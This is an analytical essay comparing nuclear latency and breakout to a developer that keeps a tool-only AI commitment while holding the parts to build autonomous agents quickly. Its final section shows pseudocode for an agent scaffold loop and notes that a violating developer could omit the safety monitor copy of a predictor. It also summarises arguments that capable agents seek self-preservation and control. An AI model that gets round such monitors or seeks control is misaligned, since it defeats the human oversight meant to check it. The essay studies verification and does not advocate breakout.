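# Latency and rapid breakout applied to autonomous AI agents

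## Nuclear latency, tool-only AI and the question that joins them

Nuclear latency is the condition of a state that could make nuclear weapons but has not. The plants that make fuel for power reactors can also make material for bombs, so a country with a large enough civil nuclear industry acquires much of what a weapons programme needs, whether or not anyone there wants a bomb. In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, his summary of a 2014 workshop in Washington, Joseph Pilat uses the term to cover facilities, materials and expertise, up to but not including full operational weaponization. Workshop participants recognised that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, allows for latency. One argued that the treaty had to do so to enter into force and win wide acceptance.

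A similar arrangement could arise in artificial intelligence. Some researchers want developers to build AI that answers questions and does bounded tasks, but not AI that pursues goals on its own. A company or government could promise to do that, keep its promise, and still hold the models, software, training material and computers it would need to make the forbidden kind of system in days. Could anyone police this arrangement? States have had a banned weapon within reach for decades, and their experience has produced a vocabulary for the problem.

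### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear writers disagree on what "latency" means. Michael Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, defines it as capability with or without intent, and hedging as latency plus intent. Ariel Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve "latency" for capability that accumulates unintentionally. The broader definition suits AI better because outsiders can rarely tell which of a company's capabilities are unintentional. Here, latency therefore means having the means to build a prohibited thing quickly without having built it, and hedging means maintaining latency as a deliberate strategy.

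Analysts in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear-armed states, and hedging helps explain why they were wrong. By Eisenstadt's count, about thirty countries have reached some degree of latency since the Second World War, and only ten of them went on to acquire the bomb. In *Never Say Never Again* (*International Security*, winter 2002–03), Levite gave the United States much of the credit, for creating a political climate that rewarded restraint. He also argued that the usual choice between pursuing a weapon and giving it up (rollback) leaves out hedging, in which a state keeps the option open and waits. He concluded that buying time is the key component of any policy against proliferation. That makes sense if a state has not yet decided, because its reasons for wanting a bomb can disappear during the delay.

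Levite and Dalton define a threshold state, the stage beyond hedging, as one that could acquire at least one nuclear explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. They also expect it to have a plan for the final steps to a weapon and some idea of how to use its position politically in the meantime. They compare the whole progression to climbing a mountain. Latency is the lower path, where walkers mix with people bound for the summit and nobody can tell them apart. The hedger has bought equipment and reached the first cliffs. The threshold state is in a base camp just below the peak, where it can stay for a long time, at some cost, while others try to force it up or down.

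Latency has an upper limit, which is awkward for the AI case. Levite and Dalton hold that a state that has produced a weapon's cores and components has arguably passed the threshold, even if it hasn't assembled them. A state within hours or days of a weapon has presumably passed it too. Their examples are India and Pakistan in the 1990s, which were "a screwdriver turn away" from the bomb. By that standard, a developer that could make an autonomous agent in days would presumably also have passed the threshold. Whether it had broken its promise would depend on whether the promise forbids having the parts or only the finished agent. The NPT raises the same problem. Eisenstadt reports that some scholars think even making weapons components would not violate the treaty, because its text is ambiguous.

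### Breakout and sneak-out

A state at the threshold can abandon its commitment in two ways. In a breakout, it makes a fast final push that others may see but cannot stop in time. In a sneak-out, it acquires the prohibited weapon in secret while appearing to comply.

As Eisenstadt explains it, "breakout time" in its technical sense covers only the production of enough weapons-grade material for one device, at plants the state has declared. Turning the material into a weapon takes longer. Analysts concentrate on the material because it is the bottleneck and they can count it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as the amount for a first weapon. Levite and Dalton think this can be very misleading because it leaves out weapon design, delivery and military planning. They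 add that sneaking would presumably take longer than breaking out, though how much longer is extremely hard to estimate.

Eisenstadt lists Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran as states that tried sneaking and were caught before they succeeded. North Korea later went ahead openly, the only NPT member to have done so. The list can't include any state that is still hiding successfully, but five failures suggest that nuclear plants are hard to keep secret and that a would-be violator has good reason to look for a route with less to hide.

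Eisenstadt describes a pattern he calls creep-out, in which a state gradually increases production at plants that inspectors already visit, until it is close enough to a weapon to make a dash for it. Of the nuclear patterns, this is the closest to the AI case.

### The same job, with a tool and with an agent

The owner of a broken washing machine describes the noise and the error code to a tool model. The model replies that the drain pump is probably blocked, explains how to check, and drafts a message to a repair shop. The owner sends the message, compares quotes and picks a day.

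With an agent, the owner types one line, "Get it fixed this week for under £150." The agent finds the receipt in the owner's email and sees that the warranty has run out. It writes to three repairers, rules out the one who quotes £200, checks the owner's calendar and books one of the others for Thursday. On Thursday the repairer cancels, and the agent books somebody else. The owner learns about most of this afterwards.

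The model may be the same in both cases. The second setup adds permission to read mail and spend money, plus a scaffold (some sources say "harness"), which is the program around the model. The scaffold gives the model observations, carries out the action it chooses, returns the result, and repeats. A tool model answers queries or does bounded tasks and does not pursue goals on its own. An autonomous agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction.

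No sharp line separates tools from agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly its behaviour aims at goals, and its affordances, the range of actions open to it. The paper gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent yet has no affordances. A developer can therefore make a system much less of an agent by removing its affordances, without reducing its intelligence. This is a problem for a tool-only rule, because the developer can also restore the affordances, and the system will be just as intelligent as before.

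Sometimes a scaffold is not enough, because a model that has mostly learned to answer questions may lose track during a job of several hundred steps. The usual remedy is post-training, which is any training after a model has learned from its main body of data. One kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Those tasks need an environment, which is a simulated or real workspace with automatic scoring. In the washing machine example, it might contain a mock inbox, a mock booking site and a check at the end that an appointment exists. Developers can also use an environment just to test a model, so a company that builds only tools has an innocent reason to own one.

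### Who wants AI to stay a tool

The agent is more convenient, so a ban on it needs a strong reason. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals so as to rule out unwanted behaviour. They argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings, because both would help it achieve that goal. Since the harm could be extreme and its probability is unknown, they apply the precautionary principle and conclude that developers should hold off on building such agents. They propose Scientist AI as an alternative, which combines a model that generates theories about the world with a second component that gives probabilistic answers to questions. They would use it to speed up research, to vet the actions that other people's agents propose, and to help build more capable AI safely, though they warn that bad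 actors could turn it into an agent.

Anthony Aguirre (2023), a physicist at the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, draws a different line in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he last revised in March 2025. He objects to systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Most systems that lack one of the three can count as "Tool AI". The chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, gives as examples a bot that bids in auctions, the Go program AlphaGo, and passive "oracles" that answer questions. Aguirre wants humans to stay closely involved in what a system does, and he wants any autonomy it has to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe the number. For the strongest guarantees, he looks to mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. He names the physicist Max Tegmark,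 Bengio and others among those who have explored this. Aguirre thinks we would lose surprisingly little by waiting, because scientists with good tools would still get most of the benefits, only later.

A rule against a combination invites hedging in a way that a rule against a single thing does not. Aguirre's rule lets a developer have autonomy in one system, generality in a second and high capability in a third. He even recommends composite systems under strict human control, in which no single part comes close to human-level general intelligence and only the whole is both general and highly capable. He intends this as a safety measure, and it may well be a good one, but much of the safety then depends on how the parts are connected, which is among the easier things to change.

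The tool-only commitment that matters for latency is a stricter one, a promise, law or treaty under which a developer builds tool models and no autonomous agents. It might well rule out Aguirre's bidding bot.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The leading AI developers sell autonomous agents openly, so none of them is working under such a commitment. In the abstract of his invited talk *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, Bengio attributes the rapid rise in agents' abilities partly to scientific advances and partly to the commercial value of automating human work. Persuasive papers will not remove that commercial incentive.

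Much of the political argument in the autumn of 2026 was instead about superintelligence, which is a matter of how capable a system is. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME in September, urged governments to act before another warning shot. A day later, after world leaders at the United Nations had called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination and asked for practical solutions. A government could prohibit superintelligence and leave every less capable agent legal.

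The question about latency therefore depends on a commitment that somebody might make later. By then, the main signatories would already have built agents and would know how to do it again, so the better nuclear comparison may be with a state that has disarmed. Pilat's workshop discussed how states can reconstitute weapons programmes they have shut down, and one participant argued that disarmament could make hedging the norm. The workshop also heard that latent capability decays, because people and facilities need exercise and a government cannot simply mothball them. Decay is less of an obstacle for AI, because software and model weights can be stored without deteriorating, and the staff of a tool company keep their skills in use through their ordinary work.

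### The strategy and its two questions

In this strategy, a developer or state under a tool-only commitment openly builds every permitted part but does not join the parts together. It trains the most capable tool models it can, builds environments to test them in, and writes scaffolds for bounded jobs, such as running a fixed series of checks on a contract. It also buys as much computing power as it can justify. If inspectors ask, it declares all of this. It does not put a capable model into a scaffold with an open-ended goal and let it run, or train the model to do well there, until it decides to break out.

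The nuclear literature covers AI only by extension. Participants at Pilat's workshop heard the argument that nuclear latency is a special case of "strategic latency", the wider problem of powerful technologies with both peaceful and military uses. Pilat's examples range from nanotechnology to biotechnology but don't include AI. The participants did not agree on whether a corporation can have latent capability. For AI, the answer has to be yes, because companies hold most of the parts needed for it.

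Three lengths of time decide whether the strategy works. Conversion time runs from the decision to convert to the first working autonomous agent. Time to decisive advantage runs from the same decision until others can no longer undo the gain. The response window, in which others can still respond usefully, runs from discovery of the violation until the advantage becomes decisive. Suppose conversion takes 3 days, other states discover the violation on day 10, and the advantage becomes decisive on day 100. Those states have 90 days to act, so a very short conversion time does not by itself mean that the violator wins. If the advantage instead became decisive on day 12, they would have only two days.

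An open hedger seems to have much less to conceal than the five states on Eisenstadt's list, which had to hide whole facilities and the people and materials that went into them. The open hedger would have to hide its decision, and then some activity on computers that everyone already knows about. The size of the difference depends on how long the final training takes and how much it stands out from the developer's ordinary work.

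The strategy could help or hinder verification. Inspectors would know from the start what an open developer owns and where it keeps it, but they might have nothing undeclared to find. Levite and Dalton point out that the IAEA can assess only whether a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete. An open hedger's declarations could be both until the day it converted. Its stock of parts would also reveal little about its plans. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, found that analysts had repeatedly seen an intention to build weapons behind nuclear programmes where there was little or none, because they did not seriously consider other motives. Other motives are stronger in AI, because a company that sells tool models wants better models, more tests and more computers anyway. An honest company would therefore own much the same things as a hedger.

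## How states have stayed close to a banned weapon within the rules

Nuclear inspectors who visit an electricity company's plutonium store also can't tell from the material what its owner wants. The IAEA therefore estimates how soon, if some of the material went missing today, it could be part of a bomb. It can do this without knowing anyone's motives.

### How long each material takes

The civilian nuclear industry handles uranium and plutonium in several forms, some much closer to use in a weapon than others. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs. A reprocessing plant can then dissolve the used fuel and separate out the plutonium, which some countries mix with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel for ordinary power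 reactors.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives a conversion time for each form of material, the time a state would need to turn it into finished metal components. (The term is narrower here than for AI.) The detection goals beside these times come from the glossary's 2001 edition and set how soon IAEA inspectors should notice that a weapon's worth of material is missing.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
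|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as oxide, scrap or fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times are short because the IAEA assumes that the state has already built its factories, practised on dummy components made of a substitute material, and built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The times also leave out moving the material to the factory and assembling the weapon. A state that hadn't made these preparations would take longer. An AI developer with tested scaffolds and environments would fit the IAEA's assumptions better than most countries do.

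Suppose inspectors check a store of plutonium metal on 1 March and the government removes some on 2 March. It could finish making weapon components by 12 March. If the inspectors return after a month, they would discover the missing plutonium on 1 April, almost three weeks too late to stop this. With plutonium oxide, the work would take three weeks and end on 23 March, so the inspectors would still be nine days late.

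The IAEA wrote in 2001 that detection time should correspond approximately to conversion time. It does for used fuel and low-enriched uranium, if one takes the slow end of each range. For the materials closest to a bomb, detection time is much longer than conversion time. More frequent visits would help, as do the cameras and seals that inspectors leave behind. But even a perfect alarm on 2 March would give other governments at most ten days to agree on what had happened and act.

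### Wohlstetter's objection

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought that better inspection could not stop states from legally getting close to a bomb. In *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976), he argued that the purpose of safeguards is timely warning, and that nobody can effectively safeguard material that is weeks, days or hours from a bomb. Inspectors look for diversion, the removal of material from its declared use. But a government can stockpile separated plutonium for its reactors for years without diverting any until the week it wants a weapon. Wohlstetter accepted that a state might skim off small amounts within the margin of measurement error, but he thought this mattered much less than what it could stockpile legally.

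Wohlstetter pointed out that the export rules of 1976 allowed a country that had promised never to make a bomb to get closer to exploding one than the United States had been in the spring of 1947, when it was the only nuclear power. American plutonium bombs were then stored in pieces in crates. Workers would have had to glue the explosives together bit by bit with slow-drying adhesive. A skilled team would have needed several days to finish one weapon, and the United States had no skilled teams at the time.

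He also estimated the cost of the last steps. Extracting plutonium from used fuel takes remote handling behind six or seven feet of shielding, in a plant that might cost $75 million to $100 million. Fresh mixed-oxide fuel is not highly radioactive, so a small laboratory costing $235,000 might be enough to extract its plutonium. Turning plutonium oxide into metal should take no more than a week, in a facility costing about $1.4 million. A country that imported fresh mixed-oxide fuel would therefore not need the expensive reprocessing plant.

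The nuclear industry replied that plutonium from power reactors makes poor bombs. It contains a lot of plutonium-240, an isotope that can start the chain reaction too early and waste most of the explosion. Wohlstetter answered that the design the United States used at Nagasaki would still have exploded with the force of around a thousand tons of TNT if the chain reaction had started at the worst possible moment. A government that wants a weapon of last resort may not much mind the smaller explosion.

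Wohlstetter admitted that earlier predictions of a rush to the bomb had been false alarms, because the forecasters had looked at what countries could do and neglected what they wanted. He still expected that a country closer to a bomb would need less incentive to build one, but Eisenstadt's count shows that most latent states have stayed latent. His argument about warning has held up better, because being close to a bomb shortens the warning others would get, whether or not the country ever builds one. The same argument applies to AI. If a tool-only developer can convert in days, an inspector who confirms once a month that it hasn't done so learns very little about what it will do next week. Wohlstetter's remedy was to extend the prohibition to any activity too close to a bomb to leave adequate warning.

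### Why most of the enrichment comes early

Low-enriched uranium has the longest conversion time in the IAEA's table because a state would still have to enrich it further. The enrichment percentages make the remaining enrichment work look greater than it is.

Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To enrich the uranium to 20 per cent uranium-235, a plant has to remove 965 of the other 993 atoms, which leaves the seven in a group of 35. Reaching 60 per cent means removing about 23 more, and going from 60 to 90 per cent, the level most analysts call weapons-grade, takes about another four. A real plant loses some uranium-235 along the way, and the effort is not strictly proportional to the number of atoms removed, but the count shows why the early stages take the most work.

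Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, or SWU. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the heavier atoms from the lighter and are connected in groups called cascades. Separative work is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the time they run and by the separating power of each (Goldston, *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, 2026). A plant that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has done about 90 per cent of the separative work needed to reach weapons-grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

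Goldston calculated that Iran had used about 55,330 separative work units to produce the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that it held in June 2025. Bringing the whole stock to 90 per cent would have taken only 564 more, so Iran had already done 99 per cent of the enrichment work.

The 564 is easy to check. Physicists assign uranium at enrichment x a value per kilogram, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)). Separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the total value of what went in. Suppose the plant splits the 440.9 kilograms into 251.9 kilograms at 90 per cent and 189.0 kilograms of leftovers at 20 per cent. The work is then 251.9 × 1.758 + 189.0 × 0.832 − 440.9 × 0.081, or about 564. (The 20 per cent leftovers are an assumption, but one that reproduces Goldston's figure.)

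The product would be enough for nine weapons, so each weapon requires about 62 SWU of further work. One cascade of 175 of Iran's IR-6 centrifuges does about 912 SWU a year, or 2.5 a day, so it could produce enough uranium for one weapon every 25 days, as Goldston estimates. The Washington Institute estimates that producing enough for one weapon from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, which would take the same cascade five and a half years.

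A rule that banned only weapons-grade uranium would permit 99 per cent of the work of making it. A tool-only commitment could have the same flaw if most of the effort of making an agent goes into the model, which the commitment allows.

### What breakout time leaves out

Analysts can calculate a state's breakout time because they know roughly how many centrifuges it has, what each can do, and how much uranium it holds at each enrichment level. Their estimates still vary a good deal. The Arms Control Association notes that many estimates assume the worst case, and that analysts disagree about how fast a state could rearrange its centrifuges and how many would break. Newer centrifuges lack the long public performance record of older ones.

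After enrichment, a state still has to turn the gas into powder, make the powder into a metal core, assemble the other components around it, and fit the result to a missile or another delivery system. These steps are easier to hide than enrichment, and it is harder to estimate how long they take. Former American officials have said they might take Iran about a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 estimated six months for the material and about two years for a bomb.

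The IAEA's estimate of one to three weeks for uranium oxide differs from those figures because it covers only the metalwork, for a state that has everything else ready. Someone can make Iran look close to a bomb by quoting the weeks, or far from one by quoting the two years. The Arms Control Association complains that people often mistake breakout time for the time needed to build a finished weapon, which makes the danger look more immediate than it is and can be used to justify a military strike.

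The association also doubts that any government would break out to build one untested bomb. Building several would take more material and time, which would give others a better chance of noticing. Goldston argues, however, that if Iran tested one weapon successfully, the prospect of eight more would be a formidable deterrent.

Breakout time has gaps as a measure, but it is based on a material that inspectors can weigh. Computing power is the obvious candidate for an equivalent in AI, though a conversion that needed little extra computing would be hard to detect that way.

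### Japan's plutonium

Wohlstetter listed Japan among the importers that worried him. Between 1968 and 1976, the United States had sent it 697 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 104 kilograms of separated plutonium. Japan's Cabinet Office reported in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) that the country had 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025. Of this, 34.5 tonnes were in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract, and 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms for a first weapon, the stock in Japan alone would be enough for more than 1,200 weapons.

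Most of the plutonium in Japan is in mixed-oxide powder or fresh fuel, which the IAEA puts in its one-to-three-week class. About two-thirds of it consists of fissile isotopes, so Japanese weapon designers would face the drawbacks of power-reactor plutonium. The IAEA still applies its 8-kilogram figure to this material. Japan would also need a weapon design, explosives and a means of delivery, which a plutonium inventory doesn't cover.

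Japan says its plutonium is for fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy* argues that reusing uranium and plutonium from spent fuel makes better use of resources and leaves less high-level waste, which is also less toxic. Japan's official principle is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose, and in 2018 the commission adopted a policy of reducing the stock, but the stock isn't shrinking much. Japan neither separated nor burned any plutonium in 2025, and in March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expected the total to be unchanged at the end of the fiscal year. The part held in Japan grew by 1.3 tonnes because fuel made in France arrived for two reactors at the Takahama power station.

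Japan accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In June 2026 the IAEA concluded that all of it had remained in peaceful activities during 2025, and it found no sign of diversion or of undeclared material. Japan's Cabinet Office publishes more than the IAEA's guidelines require, including a 3.2-kilogram difference in 2025 between the plutonium recorded and the plutonium measured at the reprocessing plants. It says such differences can come from measurement error or from plutonium sticking to equipment. The difference is less than half the amount needed for a weapon, in a stock of almost 3.8 tonnes.

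The published accounts used to be fuller, according to Matsukubo's *Reference Material*, a note for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo. Since late 2022, the commission has reported combined holdings for the two organisations that run reprocessing plants and given less detail about each stage of the process. Matsukubo expects the figures to become even less clear if Japan completes its large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho.

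A clean record can also lead to looser inspections. The IAEA's 2001 rules allowed a longer target time for detecting diversion in a country where it had concluded that everything was declared, and the current glossary describes reduced measures at some facilities in such countries. This makes more sense if the worry is a hidden plant than if it is the declared stock, because a good record doesn't lengthen the time needed to convert plutonium oxide for use in a weapon.

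### Iran and the one-year margin

Iran had much less material than Japan, and other governments trusted it much less. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003.

In 2013, when Iran reached an interim agreement with six world powers, analysts put its breakout time at two to three months. It had more than 10,000 working centrifuges and about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent, nearly enough for a weapon if enriched further. Under that agreement, Iran stopped enriching to 20 per cent and diluted or converted that stock. The full deal of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lengthened breakout time to about a year by limiting each factor used to calculate it. For 15 years, Iran could enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the gas. The Arms Control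 Association's *Appendix D*, on breakout calculations, adds that the deal left 6,104 centrifuges installed, of which Iran could use 5,060 for enrichment during the first ten years. The deal also restricted the plutonium route through a redesigned reactor and a 15-year halt to reprocessing.

The treaty-like agreement was meant to give other countries a year to respond to a rush to build a bomb. Supporters valued that time. Critics said a year was too short and objected that even this would last only a decade.

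President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and from May 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits step by step, telling the IAEA beforehand. By June 2020 it had more than a tonne of low-enriched uranium and a breakout time of three to six months. The Arms Control Association thought the openness and reversibility of these steps supported Iran's claim that they were meant to press for sanctions relief, and the US State Department saw no sign of work on a weapon. Iran had shortened its breakout time a great deal without any apparent decision to build a bomb.

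Iran then raised its enrichment level to 20 per cent in January 2021, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Iran's Nuclear Progress*, and to 60 per cent that April. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that a one-year breakout time might no longer be achievable even if diplomacy led Iran to dilute its uranium and remove its new centrifuges, because its engineers would still know how to make and run such centrifuges.

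The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* eventually put the remaining time at zero. That figure can be reached under the IAEA's definitions, which count uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as material for direct use in a weapon. If the threshold is 90 per cent, the time is a matter of weeks, such as Goldston's 25 days with one cascade and less with several. The institute traced the result back to 2003, when Iran's biggest bottleneck was a shortage of weapons-grade uranium. In its account, which Iran would dispute, Iran then shrank and camouflaged its weapons effort while building a strong, permitted enrichment industry, which supplied what the secret programme had lacked.

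### The strikes, and what the IAEA can no longer see

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In 12 days Israel and the United States wrecked Iran's other enrichment plants. A second, wider war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Nuclear sites were attacked again in that war, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

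For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, inspections seemed likely to resume. In March, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had said the country had offered to dilute its 60 per cent uranium, which Goldston thought well worth bargaining for. In June, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, expected his inspectors to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran repeated that it did not want a weapon, but Grossi replied that "intentions are not enough", according to Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026).

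By November, IAEA inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites, though they had inspected the Bushehr power station in September. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president threatened further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also said it remained committed to its safeguards obligations and would resume them when conditions allowed. At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

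The IAEA would normally check uranium enriched to 60 per cent every month, but it has not been able to verify Iran's stock since the bombing of June 2025. It also doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The IAEA lost sight of Iran's centrifuge production in February 2021, so Goldston thinks Iran could credibly have hidden at least one cascade, which would be enough for his 25-day figure.

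Iran's openness about its stock did not protect it from attack, and the attack made the stock much harder to monitor. Inspectors, who could once report its size to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, now have no access and only an old figure. The strikes presumably lengthened the time Iran would need to break out at its declared plants, but they also shifted the problem from breakout, which the IAEA was well placed to detect, towards sneak-out. The Arms Control Association had warned in 2020 that military action would only set the programme back and might push Iran towards a bomb. Without inspections, it is unclear whether the strikes have pushed Iran in that direction.

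Very short conversion times also strain the law on striking first. Air University's *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard*, by US Air Force staff, notes that the traditional rule on pre-emptive self-defence depends on seeing an imminent attack, such as an army mobilising. A latent state could finish a weapon in days or weeks without giving any such sign. The paper raises this as a research question and doesn't answer it.

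Japan has enough material on its own soil for more than a hundred times as many weapons as Iran's stock could have made in June 2025, yet inspectors gave Japan a clean report while other countries bombed Iran. The size of the stock evidently mattered less than Iran's history, its enemies and its quarrels with the inspectors. Two cases can't show whether latency usually helps or harms a state, which would take statistical studies. But an AI developer's rivals might likewise care less about how quickly it could convert than about who it was and whether they could still inspect it.

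### Warships that were meant to change

The IAEA's conversion times are estimates that no state has tested in public, but the Japanese navy tested its own estimates on ships. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped Japan's aircraft carrier tonnage but left it free to build certain support vessels. In the early 1930s the navy ordered several that a dockyard could later turn into small carriers, including the submarine tender *Taigei* and the multipurpose support ships *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*.

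The 1922 treaty had forbidden most peacetime preparation of merchant ships for war, but it lapsed at the end of 1936. The navy then subsidised fast passenger liners with conversion in mind. The two largest, *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*, had strengthened main decks, extra height between decks, and provision for aviation fuel tanks, which were of little use for carrying passengers to San Francisco.

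The navy planned to convert *Taigei* in about three months, but the work took almost four times as long, from December 1941 to November 1942. The yard had to replace the ship's troublesome diesel engines with steam turbines, and an American bomb hit the ship in dock during the Doolittle Raid of April 1942. *Tsurugizaki* took roughly a year, although it was not bombed. Among the liners, *Kasuga Maru* and *Yawata Maru* took about four months each, while *Argentina Maru* took about eleven. *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru* aren't comparable because they were unfinished when the navy took them over, so the yards had to complete the ships as well as convert them.

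The quick conversions also produced rather poor carriers. *Kasuga Maru* and *Yawata Maru* had neither catapults nor wires to stop landing aircraft, and the navy used them largely to ferry planes. Judged by conversion time alone, they would have been the programme's successes. A developer that broke its promise in order to build an agent could likewise find that its first working version fell well short of what it wanted.

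The ships show how far a plan can slip when nobody has carried it out before, although a wartime dockyard is a bad model for a data centre in most respects and steel takes longer to alter than software. The IAEA deals with this by assuming that the state has already practised, which is reasonable for nuclear weapons because a state can practise with substitute metal and still have no bomb. A developer with a tool-only commitment could not rehearse the whole conversion without building an autonomous agent. A tested estimate of how long the conversion takes would therefore have to come from work done before the commitment, or from developers who never made one.

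## Turning a tool model into an agent without further training

Developers who never promised to build only tools have turned models into agents many times, and several have published their code, which is short. If a model is already good enough, a developer can convert it by writing or downloading a scaffold, without changing the model.

### The loop

A basic scaffold fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

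```
history = goal + list of permitted actions
repeat up to 50 times:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply is "finished": stop
    result = carry_out(reply)
    history = history + reply + result
```

Suppose an office manager types a goal: find an hour next week when Priya, Tom and Lena can discuss the budget, book a room and invite them. The permitted actions are reading calendars, listing free rooms, booking a room and sending an invitation. On the first pass, the model proposes reading the three calendars, but it only writes a line of text containing the action's name and the three people's names. The program recognises the line, fetches the calendars and adds them to the history.

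On the second pass, the model works out that everyone is free on Tuesday at ten and Thursday at two. It requests a list of rooms on Tuesday, but there are none. It tries Thursday and finds Room 4, but the booking fails because somebody else has just taken the room. The program adds the error message to the history like any other result, and on the next pass the model proposes Room 6. It then sends the invitations and replies that it has finished.

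*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this cycle of planning, acting and observing as what makes a system an agent. The cycle lets the system change its approach when something goes wrong, which a single answer can't do. If Tuesday fails, for example, the system can try Thursday even though nobody wrote an instruction to do so.

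The history matters because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* demonstrates this with a chatbot that receives only the user's latest message. The user mentions wearing a blue shirt, then asks what colour the shirt is, and the chatbot can't answer until the program is changed to resend the whole conversation each time. In an agent, resending the history also preserves the goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires some persistent state to keep track of it, and they designed Scientist AI to have no persistent goals. A scaffold can give a model that state by storing it in a text file.

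The programmer could turn the office assistant back into a tool by changing one line, so that the program showed each proposal to the office manager instead of carrying it out. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) calls the change from a model that answers directly to one that directs other software "the core move that turns a predictor into an agent".

### Predictors with no goals of their own

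The loop can use a model that has no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a language model that has only learned to imitate human text can pursue a goal if the scaffold writes it into every prompt. The model then continues the text as a person with that goal probably would.

They describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent in much the same way, even by accident. The user's program would repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and carry out the answers. If the program fed new observations back in, the system could acquire situational awareness, or knowledge of its own place in the world. As a defence, they propose a second copy of Scientist AI that would estimate the risk of each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. They add that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties. A developer that wanted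 to break its promise could leave out the second copy, since it would own both.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues separated the model from the scaffold more sharply. Their predictor receives a context and a statement, and returns the probability that the statement is true. They call it "disinterested" because it is trained on a fixed body of data and never rewarded for what happens after someone uses its answers. A separate scaffold selects which questions to ask and which answers to release. If a system needs any agency, they want it in the scaffold's code, where people can inspect it.

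A predictor like this only gives probabilities, so the loop needs an extra step. The scaffold could list possible actions and query the predictor for how likely the budget meeting is to happen if the program takes each one. If the predictor gives 35 per cent for booking Tuesday at ten and 90 per cent for Thursday at two, the scaffold books Thursday. In symbols, it chooses the action *a* with the highest Q(goal | history, do(*a*)), where Q is the predictor's probability and do(*a*) means that the program carries out *a*. The preference for holding the meeting comes from the instruction to choose the highest number, which takes one line of code, and not from the predictor.

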